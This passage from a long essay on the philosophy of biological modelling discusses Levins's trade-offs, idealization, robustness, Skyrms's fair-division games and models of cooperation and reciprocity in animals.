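Levins also presented the dispute as one between formal analysis and a "dialectical" view of science, which he took from the Marxist tradition. DiFrisco and Orzack (2026), in *Biology Needs Philosophy, But What Philosophy?*, object that Levins and his co-author Richard Lewontin equate dialectical principles with familiar ideas such as feedback and non-linear change. DiFrisco and Orzack see no sign that the dialectical versions provide any understanding that clearer methods couldn't. They may well be right, but Levins's points about maximizing, zero and measurement don't depend on dialectics.

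### Limits of modellers or limits of models

The philosopher Jay Odenbaugh defended Levins in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* (2003). He argued that Orzack and Sober had refuted a claim about the formal properties of models, while Levins's claim was about people with limited abilities who study complicated systems. An equation with a hundred extra terms may be formally more general but too complicated for anyone to use.

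Hasnes-Beninson (2024), in *A strategy to what end?*, similarly reads the 1966 paper as saying that a model with all three qualities to the full would be unmanageable, not that it would be impossible. The phrase "manageable models" in the 1966 text supports this reading. But in 1993 Levins dropped that condition and wrote that it isn't possible to maximize all three at once, so his critics didn't simply invent the stronger reading.

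Orzack replied to Odenbaugh in *What, If Anything, Is “The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology?”*, arguing again that the trade-off is logically incoherent, that the classification of models based on it is arbitrary, and that it gives biologists no useful guidance. Hawk–Dove gives some support to the charge of arbitrariness, because it belongs to one class by its equations and to another by its use.

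Orzack was still a sceptic when he returned to the subject in 2012. In *Modeling in Biology*, Orzack and McLoone (2019) found about 20,800 articles from 2017 with "biology" and "modeling" in the title or abstract, of which 78 cited Levins. They conclude that the debate has done little to help biologists build better models. They acknowledge that the low citation count doesn't show Levins was wrong, since people may leave a claim uncited because they find it obvious.

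The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. *Strategies of Model Building* suggests that Levins would have accepted, as an ideal, Orzack and Sober's picture of scientists building models and then checking how well they fit the world.

### A strict trade-off

In 2009 the philosophers John Matthewson and Michael Weisberg tried to settle part of the question by distinguishing several relationships that people call trade-offs. In the weakest, improving one quality only makes another harder to achieve. In a strict trade-off, any gain in one quality reduces the other. In another, two qualities can increase together up to a point but can't both reach their maximum, as in Levins's chart.

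They found a strict trade-off between precision and one kind of generality. By precision they meant how finely a modeller specifies the quantities in a model. Suppose that five species play Hawk–Dove and that their values of V/C are 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.75. A modeller can describe the game with a wide range of V/C or a narrow one:

| Range of V/C in the model | Predicted share of Hawks | Species that fit |
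|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 20% to 80% | 5 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 30% to 50% | 2 |
| 0.38 to 0.42 | 38% to 42% | 1 |

Narrowing the range makes the prediction more exact, but it always excludes some species that could exist and can never add one. For example, narrowing it from 0.3–0.5 to 0.34–0.41 excludes a possible species with a V/C of 0.45, though the range still fits the same two existing species. More precision therefore always means less generality if generality is the number of possible systems that a model fits, but not always if it is the number of actual ones.

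This doesn't contradict Orzack and Sober. They made a model more general by adding a quantity and leaving its value open, and a biologist who then sets k to 0.5 makes it less general again. According to Levins, they accepted that a model with numbers filled in is less general than the same model with letters, but called the point trivial. It matters a great deal for game models, because no single version can both cover snakes and stags, which requires letters, and predict 40% Hawks, which requires numbers.

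The result does not concern realism. If Hawks in a species with a V/C of 0.4 have muscles that take a lot of energy to maintain, the model gives the wrong share of Hawks, however wide or narrow its range.

### Easy to test or widely applicable

Counting the systems that fit a model raises another difficulty, because Hawk–Dove assumes an infinite population of equally strong animals and so strictly fits no species. Rice (2025), in *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building*, points out that scientists often apply models to systems that don't meet the assumptions, as they do with the ideal gas law. He therefore considers two practical aims, which are to have a model that researchers can build from or test against the available experiments, and to have one that they can apply in many contexts. He argues that achieving either aim tends to make the other harder, though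 not impossible.

His first case is Kenneth Wilson's study of beetles that lay their eggs on seeds. The larvae burrow in and feed for about 26 days, so each extra egg leaves less food for the other larvae. Several models predicted how many eggs a female should lay per seed. To choose between them, Wilson ran eight experiments, measuring, for example, how crowding affects a larva's adult weight and how a female's weight affects the number of eggs she lays. Wilson could compare the models with the beetles in detail, but the numbers came from one population of one species and would be hard to use for any other.

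R. A. Fisher's general theory of natural selection is at the other extreme. It represents fitness by the rate at which a type increases or decreases per head, and it applies to any trait of any organism. But Fisher admitted that nobody would ever have the data to calculate the genetic changes in a real population, partly because there are often more possible genotypes than organisms.

Scientists can sometimes have both generality and precision. Rice's example comes from the physics of materials, where some quantities at a scale between atoms and whole objects are stable enough to measure and behave alike in materials made of different atoms. Hamilton's formula is probably the nearest equivalent among game models, because a biologist can count the mothers in a fig or on a fly pupa, and the number enters the formula the same way in both cases.

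V and C are more like Fisher's growth rates, since they are general but hard to measure. In a 1990 passage that Rice quotes, Geoffrey Parker and Maynard Smith distinguish general models, which give qualitative insight and may contain quantities that are difficult to measure, from specific models, which biologists apply quantitatively to particular species. They saw these as the ends of a continuum. Hawk–Dove is near the general end, while Hammerstein and Riechert's spider model is near the specific end.

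Rice's claim is more modest than Levins's and easier to accept. It is also harder to refute, because a model that achieves both aims counts as an exception, not a counterexample. His three cases illustrate the possibilities but can't show how common the exceptions are.

### Levins's premises after sixty years

If the limits are practical, they may have changed since 1966. Orzack and McLoone think they have, and describe Levins's claims as rooted in the "data-poor" biology of that time.

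The premise about solving the equations is the least true today. A laptop can now solve a hundred simultaneous equations numerically, and adding age groups and time lags usually slows the work without making it impossible. Orzack and McLoone mention a 2005 model of signalling in immune cells that includes hundreds of reaction steps. Zomorrodi and Segrè used similar models of cells to calculate payoffs for yeast and bacteria.

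Computing power doesn't remove every obstacle to prediction, however. Levins noted in 1993 that complex models are often more sensitive to their inputs, and in extreme cases become chaotic. If a small error doubles every generation, halving the error in the starting measurements gains only one more generation of accurate prediction. He also thought that very large models of ecosystems, epidemics and the world economy had not been noticeably more precise than simple ones. Larger models have since done well in some fields, such as weather forecasting.

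The premise about measurement still holds for much of what game models need. Orzack and McLoone cite a study that sequenced the genomes of 10,545 people and found 150 million variants, far more data than biologists could have collected in 1966. But sequencing can't show how many calves a stag would have fathered if he had not been wounded. To find out, biologists have to follow many stags until they die, which takes as long as it did in Levins's day. Even Zomorrodi and Segrè, who modelled the chemistry of a whole cell, had to try many values for how much amino acid the cells leak.

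Orzack and McLoone report that where data are plentiful, biologists increasingly look for a model that fits one particular system and may be useless elsewhere. They still accept the trade-off, following Levins's first strategy. To choose between candidate models, many use the Akaike Information Criterion, a score that rewards fit to the data and penalizes every adjustable quantity. The penalty is needed because extra quantities let a model fit the accidents of one data set, which makes it worse at predicting the next. This is a partly statistical answer to Levins's question about why anyone stops adding terms.

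Whether his third premise holds, that the solution would mean nothing to us, depends on what the model is for. A fishery manager who needs to know how many fish to catch can use a number from a computer without understanding where it came from, but a biologist who wants to know why fights are limited needs to understand what produced the result. In the game with ten strategies, a computer finds the balanced mix for any given payoffs almost instantly, but the formula still has millions of terms.

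Modellers can partly get round this by changing one payoff at a time to see its effect, as an experimenter would. In *Levins and the Lure of Artificial Worlds*, Bullock examines why some modellers go further and treat simulations as possible sources of empirical data about the real world. A simulation can show only what follows from its assumptions, but that may still be informative. Suppose a detailed simulation of stags included infection, weather, age and antler size, and the share of Hawks turned out to depend almost entirely on the average gain from winning divided by the average loss from a wound. That ratio is the V/C of the simple model, so the modeller would have some reason to think that the other details could be left out for stags.

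## How modellers justify their simplifications

A modeller who gives up realism still has to explain why anyone should believe the results. Some simplifications need more defence than others. *Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology* (Godfrey-Smith, 2006) distinguishes abstraction from idealization. Abstraction leaves things out of a description that is still literally true, while idealization treats something as having features it clearly doesn't have.

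"A stag that loses an all-out fight loses five future calves on average" is an abstraction. It leaves out infection and the weather, but it is true of the stags in the earlier example. "The population is infinitely large" is an idealization, because it is false of every species. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the statement is still true once the missing details are added. The statement about calves is still true after a biologist learns how the stags died, but a count of the deer would show that the population is finite.

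Hawk–Dove contains both kinds:

| Simplification | Kind |
|---|---|
| The table doesn't specify a species | Abstraction |
| One payoff combines wounds, meals and lost time | Abstraction, if the average is right |
| V and C never change | Idealization |
| The population is infinite | Idealization |
| Any two animals are equally likely to meet | Nearly always an idealization |
| Offspring always inherit a parent's whole strategy | Idealization for deer, close to the truth for asexual microbes |

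Godfrey-Smith sorts simple genetic models in much the same way, and he places the replicator equation among the idealizations. He contrasts it with George Price's 1972 equation, which calculates how the average of a trait changes over one generation from the number of offspring each individual actually had. Price's equation is true of any asexual population, whatever its size, but it can't predict offspring counts because a biologist must already have them to use it.

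It can be hard to leave something out of an equation without assuming something false. A biologist describing a fight in words can leave out where the animals live, but a modeller calculating a Hawk's average payoff needs to know how often Hawks meet each other. Modellers who leave out location usually assume that Hawks meet in proportion to their numbers, which amounts to claiming that location makes no difference to how often they meet.

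People who idealize may forget that the features they imagined away exist, while people who abstract may start to treat the summary as an extra thing in the world. When stags fight, for example, C summarizes harms such as infected wounds and is not a further harm. Godfrey-Smith judges an idealization by its purpose, so he thinks a wildly unrealistic one can still be good.

### Showing that something is possible

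One purpose is to refute a claim that something can't happen. Huxley and Lorenz thought that restraint in fights existed for the good of the species. The case against them from Hawk–Dove goes like this:

1. In the model, a strategy spreads only because the individuals that use it have more offspring. There is one well-mixed population, so groups can't compete.
2. If an injury costs more than the prize is worth, the population settles at a mix in which some animals always hold back.
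3. Restraint can therefore last without any selection between groups.

The argument holds whenever V is less than C, so it requires no measurements. Its false assumptions do little harm as long as they don't inadvertently reintroduce group selection, which random meetings rule out.

However, the argument shows only what can happen in an imaginary population, and Huxley was writing about real animals. The same model shows that all-out fighting can also evolve when V is greater than C. Individual selection could explain why mule deer hold back, but the model doesn't rule out other explanations. The argument also has to be free of mistakes. Maynard Smith and Price presented Retaliator as a restrained, stable strategy, but it failed their own second condition for stability.

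This defence therefore works best when biologists disagree about whether some cause is necessary. Once they agree that restraint doesn't require group selection, a possibility proof adds little more.

### Isolating one cause

A more ambitious defence treats a model like a laboratory experiment. Levins described modellers who, to see one process clearly, ignore factors they know are at work or assume a symmetry that is rare in nature. Hawk–Dove makes all animals equally strong, so only the prize and the injury affect who should fight. A physicist does something similar by dropping a feather in a vacuum. The philosopher Uskali Mäki holds that a model can support true claims because it can represent one isolated mechanism correctly even if everything else in the model is false.

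The defence assumes that the isolated cause works the same way when other causes are present. This holds for gravity, which pulls on a feather just as hard in air as in a vacuum, so a physicist can calculate its effect first and add air resistance later.

Causes in a game don't always combine so neatly. When Hawks and Doves coexist in the basic model, doubling C halves the share of Hawks. Under the convention described earlier, in which first arrivals play Hawk and second arrivals play Dove, doubling C changes nothing. The effect of deadlier wounds on the share of Hawks disappears because two Hawks never meet, not because another cause outweighs it.

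Modellers can justify a simplification by putting the missing causes back and seeing whether the effect survives. According to Levins, many researchers already work this way, exploring a question with simple models and then checking the results with simulations. This is a better defence than saying that the basic model describes what happens if nothing else interferes. That claim is true, but the model doesn't help the biologist find out what else interferes.

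### What a failed prediction refutes

Game models usually assume that natural selection has already brought a population to an ESS. Critics have objected that this takes perfect adaptation for granted. In a 1978 review of optimization models, Maynard Smith replied that a test of such a model is not a test of whether nature optimizes. The modeller assumes that selection finds the best of the available options, and tests the other assumptions, which concern what the animals are able to do, what selection favours, and how the trait is inherited. (The phenotypic gambit is an assumption of the last sort.)

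"Optimization" is a slightly odd word for games, because the stable mix of Hawks and Doves is worse for the population than Doves alone would be. In a game, the best option is only the best reply to what the others are doing. Apart from this difference, the same defence applies to games.

When lone fig wasp mothers had more sons than the models predicted, biologists looked for something the models had left out, such as the sons' work in tunnelling through the wall of the fig. They didn't conclude that selection had failed to improve the wasps' sex ratios.

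In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that biologists could always replace a failed adaptive explanation with another, so no observation would ever count against the idea that a trait was an adaptation. Hammerstein and Riechert's streamside spiders show why the complaint has force. Immigration from drier country was a plausible cause of the spiders' unexpected fights, but if it hadn't been, someone could have revised the payoffs or added another strategy.

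But some repairs are better than others because biologists can check them separately. Suppose a lone *Kradibia tentacularis* mother lays 100 eggs. At the tunnelling success rates given earlier (63% for one male, 89% for four), about 62 of her 99 daughters should escape if she has one son, and about 85 of her 96 if she has four, so she gains by having the extra sons. The measured rates don't depend on the sex ratios that the repair was meant to explain. The spider explanation would have similar independent support if someone measured how many spiders move between the habitats and found enough of them.

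Modellers who use this defence sometimes forget that if no failed prediction can count against the assumption that selection optimizes, a successful one isn't much evidence for it.

### Results that several models share

Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models, rather than trying to justify one false model at a time as the defences above do. Even a flexible model contains artificial assumptions, so a biologist can't be sure whether a result comes from the biology or from those assumptions. He therefore suggested using models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all give similar results, they support what he called a robust theorem.

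His example was that uncertain environments favour variety within a species, or at least broad tolerance. Suppose 60% of years are wet and 40% are dry. A wet-adapted type multiplies by 2 in a wet year and by 0.5 in a dry one, and a dry-adapted type does the reverse. Parents that produce half of each type multiply by 1.25 every year. Parents that produce only the wet-adapted type multiply by 2^0.6 × 0.5^0.4, or about 1.15, per year over many years, so the mixture does better. If 60% of the *places* are wet instead, and each generation spreads over all of them, wet-adapted parents multiply by 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.4, and specializing is best.

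Levins reached this conclusion about uncertainty using three models. The first had a few distinct environments, and every type had a tolerance curve of the same shape. The second had a continuous range of environments, and the shape of the curve could vary as long as the area under it stayed fixed. Neither included genetics, so he added a third model with one gene and two alleles.

Orzack and Sober objected that models may agree because of something they have in common and not because of something about the world. If biologists know that one of the models is true, whatever all of them imply must also be true. But Levins's models are all false, and it isn't obvious why several false models should be more trustworthy than one.

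Levins's slogan depends heavily on the word "independent". Suppose each of three models has a 30% chance of giving a certain result only because of a false assumption. If their false assumptions are unrelated, the chance that this is true of all three is 0.3³, or about 3%. If all three share the same false assumption, the chance may still be 30%, and adding a fourth model with that assumption won't reduce it.

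Levins himself gave an example of the danger. Two quite different models implied that species that can multiply faster have smaller populations on average. One was the standard equation for a population approaching a ceiling, and the other was a system of many predators and prey with no ceiling. They agreed because, in both, a high growth rate also makes an overcrowded population crash faster, an effect nobody intended when defining the growth rate. He also noted that adding deaths from other causes to the first equation can reverse the result. With a ceiling of 1,000 and an extra death rate of 0.1, for example, a population settles at 500 if its growth rate is 0.2 and at 800 if its growth rate is 0.5.

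Levins was able to call that theorem fragile only because he had looked for the assumption the models shared and knew what to change. Agreement between models is useful evidence when someone has seriously tried to find assumptions under which they would disagree.

### Dividing a cake

In the 1990s the philosopher Brian Skyrms used evolutionary game theory to explain why people with equal claims to something tend to divide it equally. He used the Nash demand game described earlier, with players dividing a cake. In a simple version, modest players demand a third of the cake, fair players half and greedy players two thirds.

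Modest players always get their third. Fair players get a half unless they meet a greedy player, and greedy players get two thirds only from modest ones. The result depends on the starting mix:

| Modest, fair, greedy at the start | Their average payoffs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, 40%, 30% | 0.33, 0.35, 0.20 | Everyone becomes fair |
| 50%, 10%, 40% | 0.33, 0.30, 0.33 | Half modest, half greedy |

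A population can get stuck in the second outcome, even though it wastes a third of the cake on average. Players there average 0.33 each, but a rare fair player would average only 0.25, so fair play can't spread.

Skyrms also modelled a cake cut into ten slices, with players free to demand any number of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that fair division evolved from about 62% of randomly chosen starting populations. This result only weakly explains a very widespread habit. The 62% figure also depends on treating every starting mix as equally likely, and nobody knows what mixes our ancestors started from.

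The result became much stronger when Skyrms let players meet others with the same strategy more often than they would by chance. If a strategy has a share p of the population, one of its users meets another with probability p + e(1 − p), where e measures the correlation. At e = 0.2, fair division is almost certain.

In the three-strategy game, the trap stops being stable once e exceeds one sixth. At e = 0.2, for example, greedy players meet each other more often and do worse, so their share of the population falls to 37.5%. A rare fair player then meets another fair player 20% of the time and a modest one 50% of the time, and earns 0.35 on average. Everyone else averages 0.33, so fair players can invade.

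D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, asked why greedy players should be especially likely to meet each other, since they get nothing when they do. Fair players gain from meeting their own kind, modest players have no reason to care whom they meet, and greedy players do better by avoiding one another. If players can influence whom they meet, the correlation, or tendency to meet one's own kind, should differ between strategies.

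They simulated finite populations in which players meet in pairs. With random meetings, and again with everyone correlated, their results closely matched those of Skyrms, who had used the replicator equation. His conclusion therefore survived the change from infinite to finite populations. It did not survive a change in who correlates. The same calculation as before, for an infinite population, gives an idea of why:

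| Who seeks or avoids their own kind (by 0.2) | Greedy share in the trap | Payoff of a rare fair player (others get 0.33) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 0.25 |
| Everyone seeks it | 37.5% | 0.35 |
| Only fair players seek it | 50% | 0.30 |
| Fair players seek it, greedy players avoid it | 62.5% | 0.25 |

In the simulations, the trap came back when only fair players sought out their own kind. The set of starting populations that led to the trap grew by about 67% when greedy players also avoided one another, and by roughly another 13% when D'Arms and colleagues lowered players' payoffs to reflect the effort of being choosy, which modest players never have to make. They call the resulting set very considerable, but they report only how much it grew, so fair division may still have been the more likely outcome.

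They also proposed three tests for explanations of this kind. The situation in the model must have been common in human evolution, the result must hold when the starting conditions and other settings change, and the explanation must work for more than one process, such as genetic inheritance or learning. Skyrms's model is vulnerable on the first test, because people dividing a cake seldom face a referee who takes it away. The rule could be read more loosely to mean that food spoils while people argue over it. But people who argue over food usually know each other, which again makes random meetings unrealistic.

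The last two tests conflict in Skyrms's case. He thought that fair division was so stable that the details of the process hardly mattered, but the reason to expect correlation is one of those details. Relatives often live near each other and share genes, so under genetic inheritance individuals may well meet others with the same strategy. Children who learn from their parents and play with their siblings could produce the same pattern. Adults who work out for themselves what to demand have no such tendency. It is therefore hard to see how Skyrms can have both a general explanation and a nearly certain result.

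A reply published in 2000, *Evolutionary Explanations of Distributive Justice*, developed a spatial model of the same game. If people deal with their neighbours and copy them, similar strategies can cluster without anyone having to look for a partner. This gives a reason for correlation, at least where people can't easily choose whom they deal with.

The result may still depend on the choice of game. Ernst (2005), in *Robustness and Conceptual Analysis in Evolutionary Game Theory*, points out that interacting with neighbours strongly favours fairness in the cake game but hardly helps cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Dividing a population into partly isolated groups can help fairness in the cake game but hurt cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a single immigrant defector can ruin a cooperative group. Philosophers have used both games as models of fairness or something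 close to it, so a critic can ask why a modeller chose one over the other.

Ernst suggests answering the critic by defining a class of "fairness games". Each game has a greedy outcome that rational players might reach and a different, fair outcome that is Pareto efficient, meaning nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. If some mechanism made the fair outcome more likely in *every* game of this class, the result would not depend on which of them the modeller chose. Ernst thinks correlation might be such a mechanism.

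The third condition in the definition doesn't pick out fairness. Ernst states that an equal split is the only Pareto efficient outcome in a bargaining game, but a 70–30 split is also Pareto efficient, because the player with 30 can gain only at the other's expense. Modellers often don't specify what these models are meant to explain. Volkov also addresses this problem in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, but does so by tying morality to emotions with particular functions.

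Even if fairness games could be defined perfectly, a result that held in all of them would show only that correlation between strategies would have favoured fairness wherever it existed. Models cannot be used to establish whether our ancestors interacted with others who used the same strategy often enough for this to happen, because that is a question about history.

### One equation for genes and for learning

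The replicator equation lends support to Skyrms's claim that the process hardly matters, because it describes both inheritance and several kinds of learning. Grüne-Yanoff (2013), in *Models of Mechanisms*, argues that the same result was not reached independently in biology and psychology, which would mean that the agreement between them is not evidence of robustness.

One of his examples is learning from reward. Suppose a person plays Hawk with probability P and then receives a payoff u, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. After playing Hawk, the person's new probability is u + (1 − u)P. After playing Dove, it is (1 − u)P. With P = 0.4 and u = 0.1, it rises to 0.46 in the first case and falls to 0.36 in the second. If Hawk earns u₁ on average and Dove earns u₂, the expected change is

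P(1 − P)(u₁ − u₂),

which has exactly the form of the replicator equation for two strategies. But P is now a probability in one person's behaviour, and nobody has been born or has died.

Grüne-Yanoff lists several false assumptions that the learning versions need but the biological one doesn't. A learner has to recognize which strategy it or someone else is using, whereas a stag can inherit a strategy without recognizing it. Fitness is a rate of multiplication, so it fits the equation directly, but a learning rule fits only if it has a particular form, and equally plausible rules lead to different equations. Learners also make mistakes, which the models average out. In some models of how beliefs change, the predicted outcome takes so long to arrive that, according to one economist, it wouldn't matter to humans.

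The biological version has false assumptions of its own, such as the absence of sexual reproduction. Grüne-Yanoff compares the equation to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. Viewers who see a rabbit overlook the flaws in its mouth and ears, while those who see a duck overlook different flaws. The animals aren't similar just because one drawing can depict both, and he concludes that the equation likewise doesn't show that inheritance and learning share a mechanism.

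He may go too far in saying that they share little or nothing. In both cases, whatever does better than average becomes more common, and in a large population with two strategies that is enough to determine the kind of outcome. The cake game is harder because it has three strategies and the answer depends on who meets whom. Siblings may meet because they live together, while a greedy adult may look for someone modest, and a modeller can't work out from the equation which of these to include.

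## Models of cooperation that name no actual behaviour

Skyrms's players each claimed a share of a cake, but many models of cooperation don't specify what the players do. One player loses some payoff and another gains some, and the modeller never says whether anyone has shared food or kept watch.

Eriksson, Strimling and Cownden (2017), in *A popular misapplication of evolutionary modeling to the study of human cooperation*, treat the failure to name an actual behaviour as a basic mistake. They accept the phenotypic gambit when a researcher starts with a behaviour and works out its effect on fitness from the animal's life history and surroundings. They object to an influential line of research on human cooperation that looks similar but defines cooperation by its immediate costs and benefits to fitness. That definition already specifies the immediate effects on fitness, so the modeller only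 has to add them up over a lifetime.

### Paying a cost to give a benefit

These models often use a Prisoner's Dilemma with only two numbers. A cooperator loses c and its partner gains b, which is larger than c. Two cooperators therefore get b − c each, and two defectors get nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets b and the cooperator gets −c.

Now let the players meet repeatedly, with a probability w of another round after each one, so that they play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Two Tit for Tat players earn (b − c)/(1 − w) each. A constant defector gets b from a Tit for Tat player in the first round and nothing afterwards. Defectors therefore can't invade a population of Tit for Tat players if

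(b − c)/(1 − w) > b, or more simply w > c/b.

If help is worth three times what it costs, for example, the chance of another round has to be above one third.

Both b and c are defined as effects on fitness, and the calculation only adds them up and compares the totals. Eriksson and colleagues call this a "closed theoretical loop" and conclude that such models can't make predictions or provide insight into the origin of human cooperation.

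Hamilton, by contrast, based his formula for sex ratios on a specific act, laying a male egg instead of a female one, and worked out the act's payoff from where the wasps mate.

Giving away meat is an equally definite human act. Suppose a hunter kills an animal that would make 40 meals, but the hunter's family can eat only ten before the rest spoils. The family loses almost nothing by giving away the other 30, so there is no dilemma and the hunter needs no repayment. If the animal makes only ten meals, each one given away is a loss, and its size depends on how hungry the family is. A modeller who starts with a benefit b and a cost c has already assumed how much the giver loses, which is much of what an explanation of sharing would have to establish.

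Modellers still work this way. In *The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition* (2026), individuals differ in a visible trait, and a cooperator is less likely to help those whose trait is further from its own. The rule for recognizing a partner is quite detailed, but the model labels the help C without specifying what it consists of.

A contribution to a 2018 symposium, *Empirical Support and Relevance for Models of the Evolution of Cooperation*, points out that simulated agents are built able to cooperate or defect, so these models can't show what physical or mental capacities cooperation requires. Tit for Tat, for instance, only works if an animal can tell its partners apart and remember what each did last time, and the modeller simply assumes it can do both.

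Without a definite behaviour, it is also hard to agree on what counts as cooperation. Tarnita and Traulsen's objection to using the word where growth rates differ was one example. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) collects several conflicting definitions. According to one, cooperation leaves everyone involved better off, so it needn't involve the net loss that a cooperator suffers in the model above. Another counts a helpful act as cooperative if selection favours it because the helper gains directly. But suppose that helping gives an animal one extra offspring while the average animal in the population gains two. The helper does better than if it had done nothing, but its strategy is declining, and the definition doesn't settle whether it cooperates.

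Eriksson and colleagues go a little too far when they say that the models can't make predictions. The condition w > c/b implies that people should help more when they expect to meet again, and an experimenter can test this by choosing w and setting b and c in money. Such a test can show how people respond to repeated games, but not that their ancestors faced a similar game whose payoffs were children, so the complaint about origins still stands.

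### Testing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on animals

The repeated game entered biology mainly through two papers, by Robert Trivers in 1971 and by Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton in 1981. Leimar and McNamara reread both and found less about animals in them than their reputation suggests. Leimar and McNamara use "reciprocity" strictly, for a continuing exchange between two individuals in which each could gain immediately by cheating and each withholds help from a partner that cheats. Trivers discussed cleaner fish and the warning calls of birds, but neither case fits this definition. A grouper that doesn't eat its cleaner is preserving a service it will need again. Leimar and McNamara conclude that humans are the only species for which Trivers claimed strict reciprocity was important.

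Axelrod and Hamilton relied on two computer tournaments in which scientists entered strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Tit for Tat, submitted by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, won both. They suggested applications ranging from cleaner fish to birds in neighbouring territories, but proposed no decisive observation or experiment. Leimar and McNamara think their paper owes its influence more to what it suggested than to what it demonstrated.

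Tit for Tat has the same flaw that Retaliator had in 1973. In a population of Tit for Tat players, an animal that always cooperates does as well as the rest, so such animals can become common by chance. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both types score 30 over ten rounds. An animal that always defects scores 14 against Tit for Tat but 50 against an unconditional cooperator, so defectors can invade once unconditional cooperators make up more than four ninths of the population.

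The best-known early test on animals used sticklebacks. These small fish sometimes swim towards a predator, alone or in pairs, perhaps to find out how dangerous it is. In 1987 Manfred Milinski let a single stickleback approach a live predator beside a mirror. Depending on the mirror's angle, the reflection either kept pace like a cooperating partner or seemed to fall behind like a defecting one. The fish swam closer to the predator when its reflection kept pace, and Milinski concluded that sticklebacks play Tit for Tat.

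But a fish that feels safer in company might behave in much the same way. According to Leimar and McNamara, it is also unclear whether inspecting a predator is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It would be one only if a fish did better by hanging back whatever its partner did, and observers can't tell this from how close it swims to the predator.

Vampire bats give stronger evidence. A bat that has failed to find blood may get a meal from a roost mate, which regurgitates some of its own. Gerald Wilkinson proposed in 1984 that the bats reciprocate. In 2013 he and Gerald Carter reported on captive bats from which they had withheld food. Help received earlier predicted who fed whom better than kinship or harassment did. The behaviour is definite, and researchers can record each donation. Leimar and McNamara accept that some form of reciprocity may be one factor, along with help for relatives and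 the choice of cooperative partners. But the bats share food in a network, not in fixed pairs like the players in a repeated two-player game, so a bat refused by one partner may be able to turn to another.

In 1995 Kevin Clements and David Stephens avoided the problem of unknown payoffs by setting the payoffs themselves. They rewarded pairs of blue jays with different amounts of food depending on what both birds did. The jays didn't learn to cooperate when the rewards formed a Prisoner's Dilemma, but they did when cooperating earned more than defecting whatever the partner did. The birds were evidently able to cooperate, so their failure to do so in the dilemma came from the incentives. However, the task was artificial, and the payoffs were food rather than offspring.

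Rats have also mostly failed to cooperate in games of this kind. In one study both rats cooperated in almost half the rounds, but the sequence of their choices matched neither Tit for Tat nor the strategies theorists had found to be stable. In other experiments, rats became somewhat more helpful after receiving help. Nobody knows how much this matters to rats in the wild.

Leimar and McNamara regard the importance of reciprocity in animals as unsettled. They cite a 2009 review by Tim Clutton-Brock, who found little firm evidence of reciprocity in animal societies and thought other explanations mattered more. After four decades of interest in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, there are only a few possible cases. The bats are probably the best of these, but even they don't fit the model closely.

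### Help that needs no repayment

An animal can help others by looking after itself, which biologists call by-product mutualism. Suppose a hawk attacks flocks equally often whatever their size and takes one bird each time. A bird that joins a flock of nine has a one-in-ten chance of being taken, and it lowers the other birds' chance from one in nine to one in ten. The joiner has helped the other nine without giving anything up, so it needs nothing in return and has no reason to cheat.

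Some organisms invest resources in getting more of these by-products. Certain plants, for example, feed ants, and the ants protect the plant from its enemies as they forage. Richard Connor named this pseudo-reciprocity in 1986. The plant uses resources to make the food, but it doesn't need to punish ants that fail to protect it, because foraging is in the ants' own interest.

Partner choice is another alternative. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the two players cannot leave each other, while many animals can leave their partners. Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein compared such situations to markets, in which one class of traders makes offers and the other chooses among them. For example, insects that produce sugary secretions may compete for the same ants, which can go to whichever insect offers the most.

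The freedom to leave can also help cheats, which may exploit one partner after another. With the payoffs used above, a cheat that always finds a new cooperator immediately gets 5 per round, compared with 3 for a cooperator that stays with a cooperative partner. If finding each new partner takes a whole round in which the cheat gets nothing, it averages 2.5 per round. Whether a cheat does better than a cooperator therefore depends on how long it takes to find a new partner, which a two-player table doesn't include.

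These explanations can be hard to tell apart, as with birds that mob a predator. A field experiment on pied flycatchers supported reciprocity between neighbours, but Leimar and McNamara give reasons to consider alternatives. Parents with a nest nearby often start the mobbing, and birds that join later run less risk and are more likely to drive the predator away. Many of the birds that join belong to other species, and keeping track of which of them had helped would require surprisingly sophisticated minds.

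In all these cases an observer might see one animal help and later receive help. The explanations differ in whether the partner could have gained immediately by cheating, and a biologist can find that out only by studying the act. A modeller who labels the choices C and D and gives them Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs has assumed that cheating brings an immediate gain. Eriksson and colleagues wrote about humans, but their complaint seems to apply to animals too.

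In *The evolutionary and ecological consequences of cooperation*, West, Dewar and colleagues describe major advances in explaining cooperation over the past 30 years, which they credit to combining theory with data. Much of that theory concerns inclusive fitness, which counts an animal's effects on the reproduction of its relatives as well as its own. Under its best-known result, Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative if rb > c, where r is their relatedness. The rule is as abstract as w > c/b, but biologists have applied it to definite behaviours, such as raising another pair's chicks, and they can measure relatedness and count chicks.

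Studying a definite behaviour also lets researchers ask new questions. For example, birds that breed cooperatively are more common in harsh environments. West and colleagues report that, in reconstructions of the birds' evolutionary history, cooperative breeders moved from benign to harsh environments at twice the rate of other birds, but cooperative breeding was no more likely to evolve in harsh environments. These findings contradict biologists' usual assumption that harsh conditions favoured helping. A theory can therefore start with b and c, as long as someone later finds out what they stand for.

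### What abstract models are for

The philosopher Eckhart Arnold thinks this later step has almost never happened for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In *How Models Fail* (2015), he writes that these simulations have had practically no successful empirical applications in more than 30 years. In *Simulation Models of the Evolution of Cooperation as Proofs of Logical Possibilities* (2013), he argues that they can at best prove that something is logically possible. As the case of limited fighting showed, such a proof is useful mainly when someone has denied the possibility.

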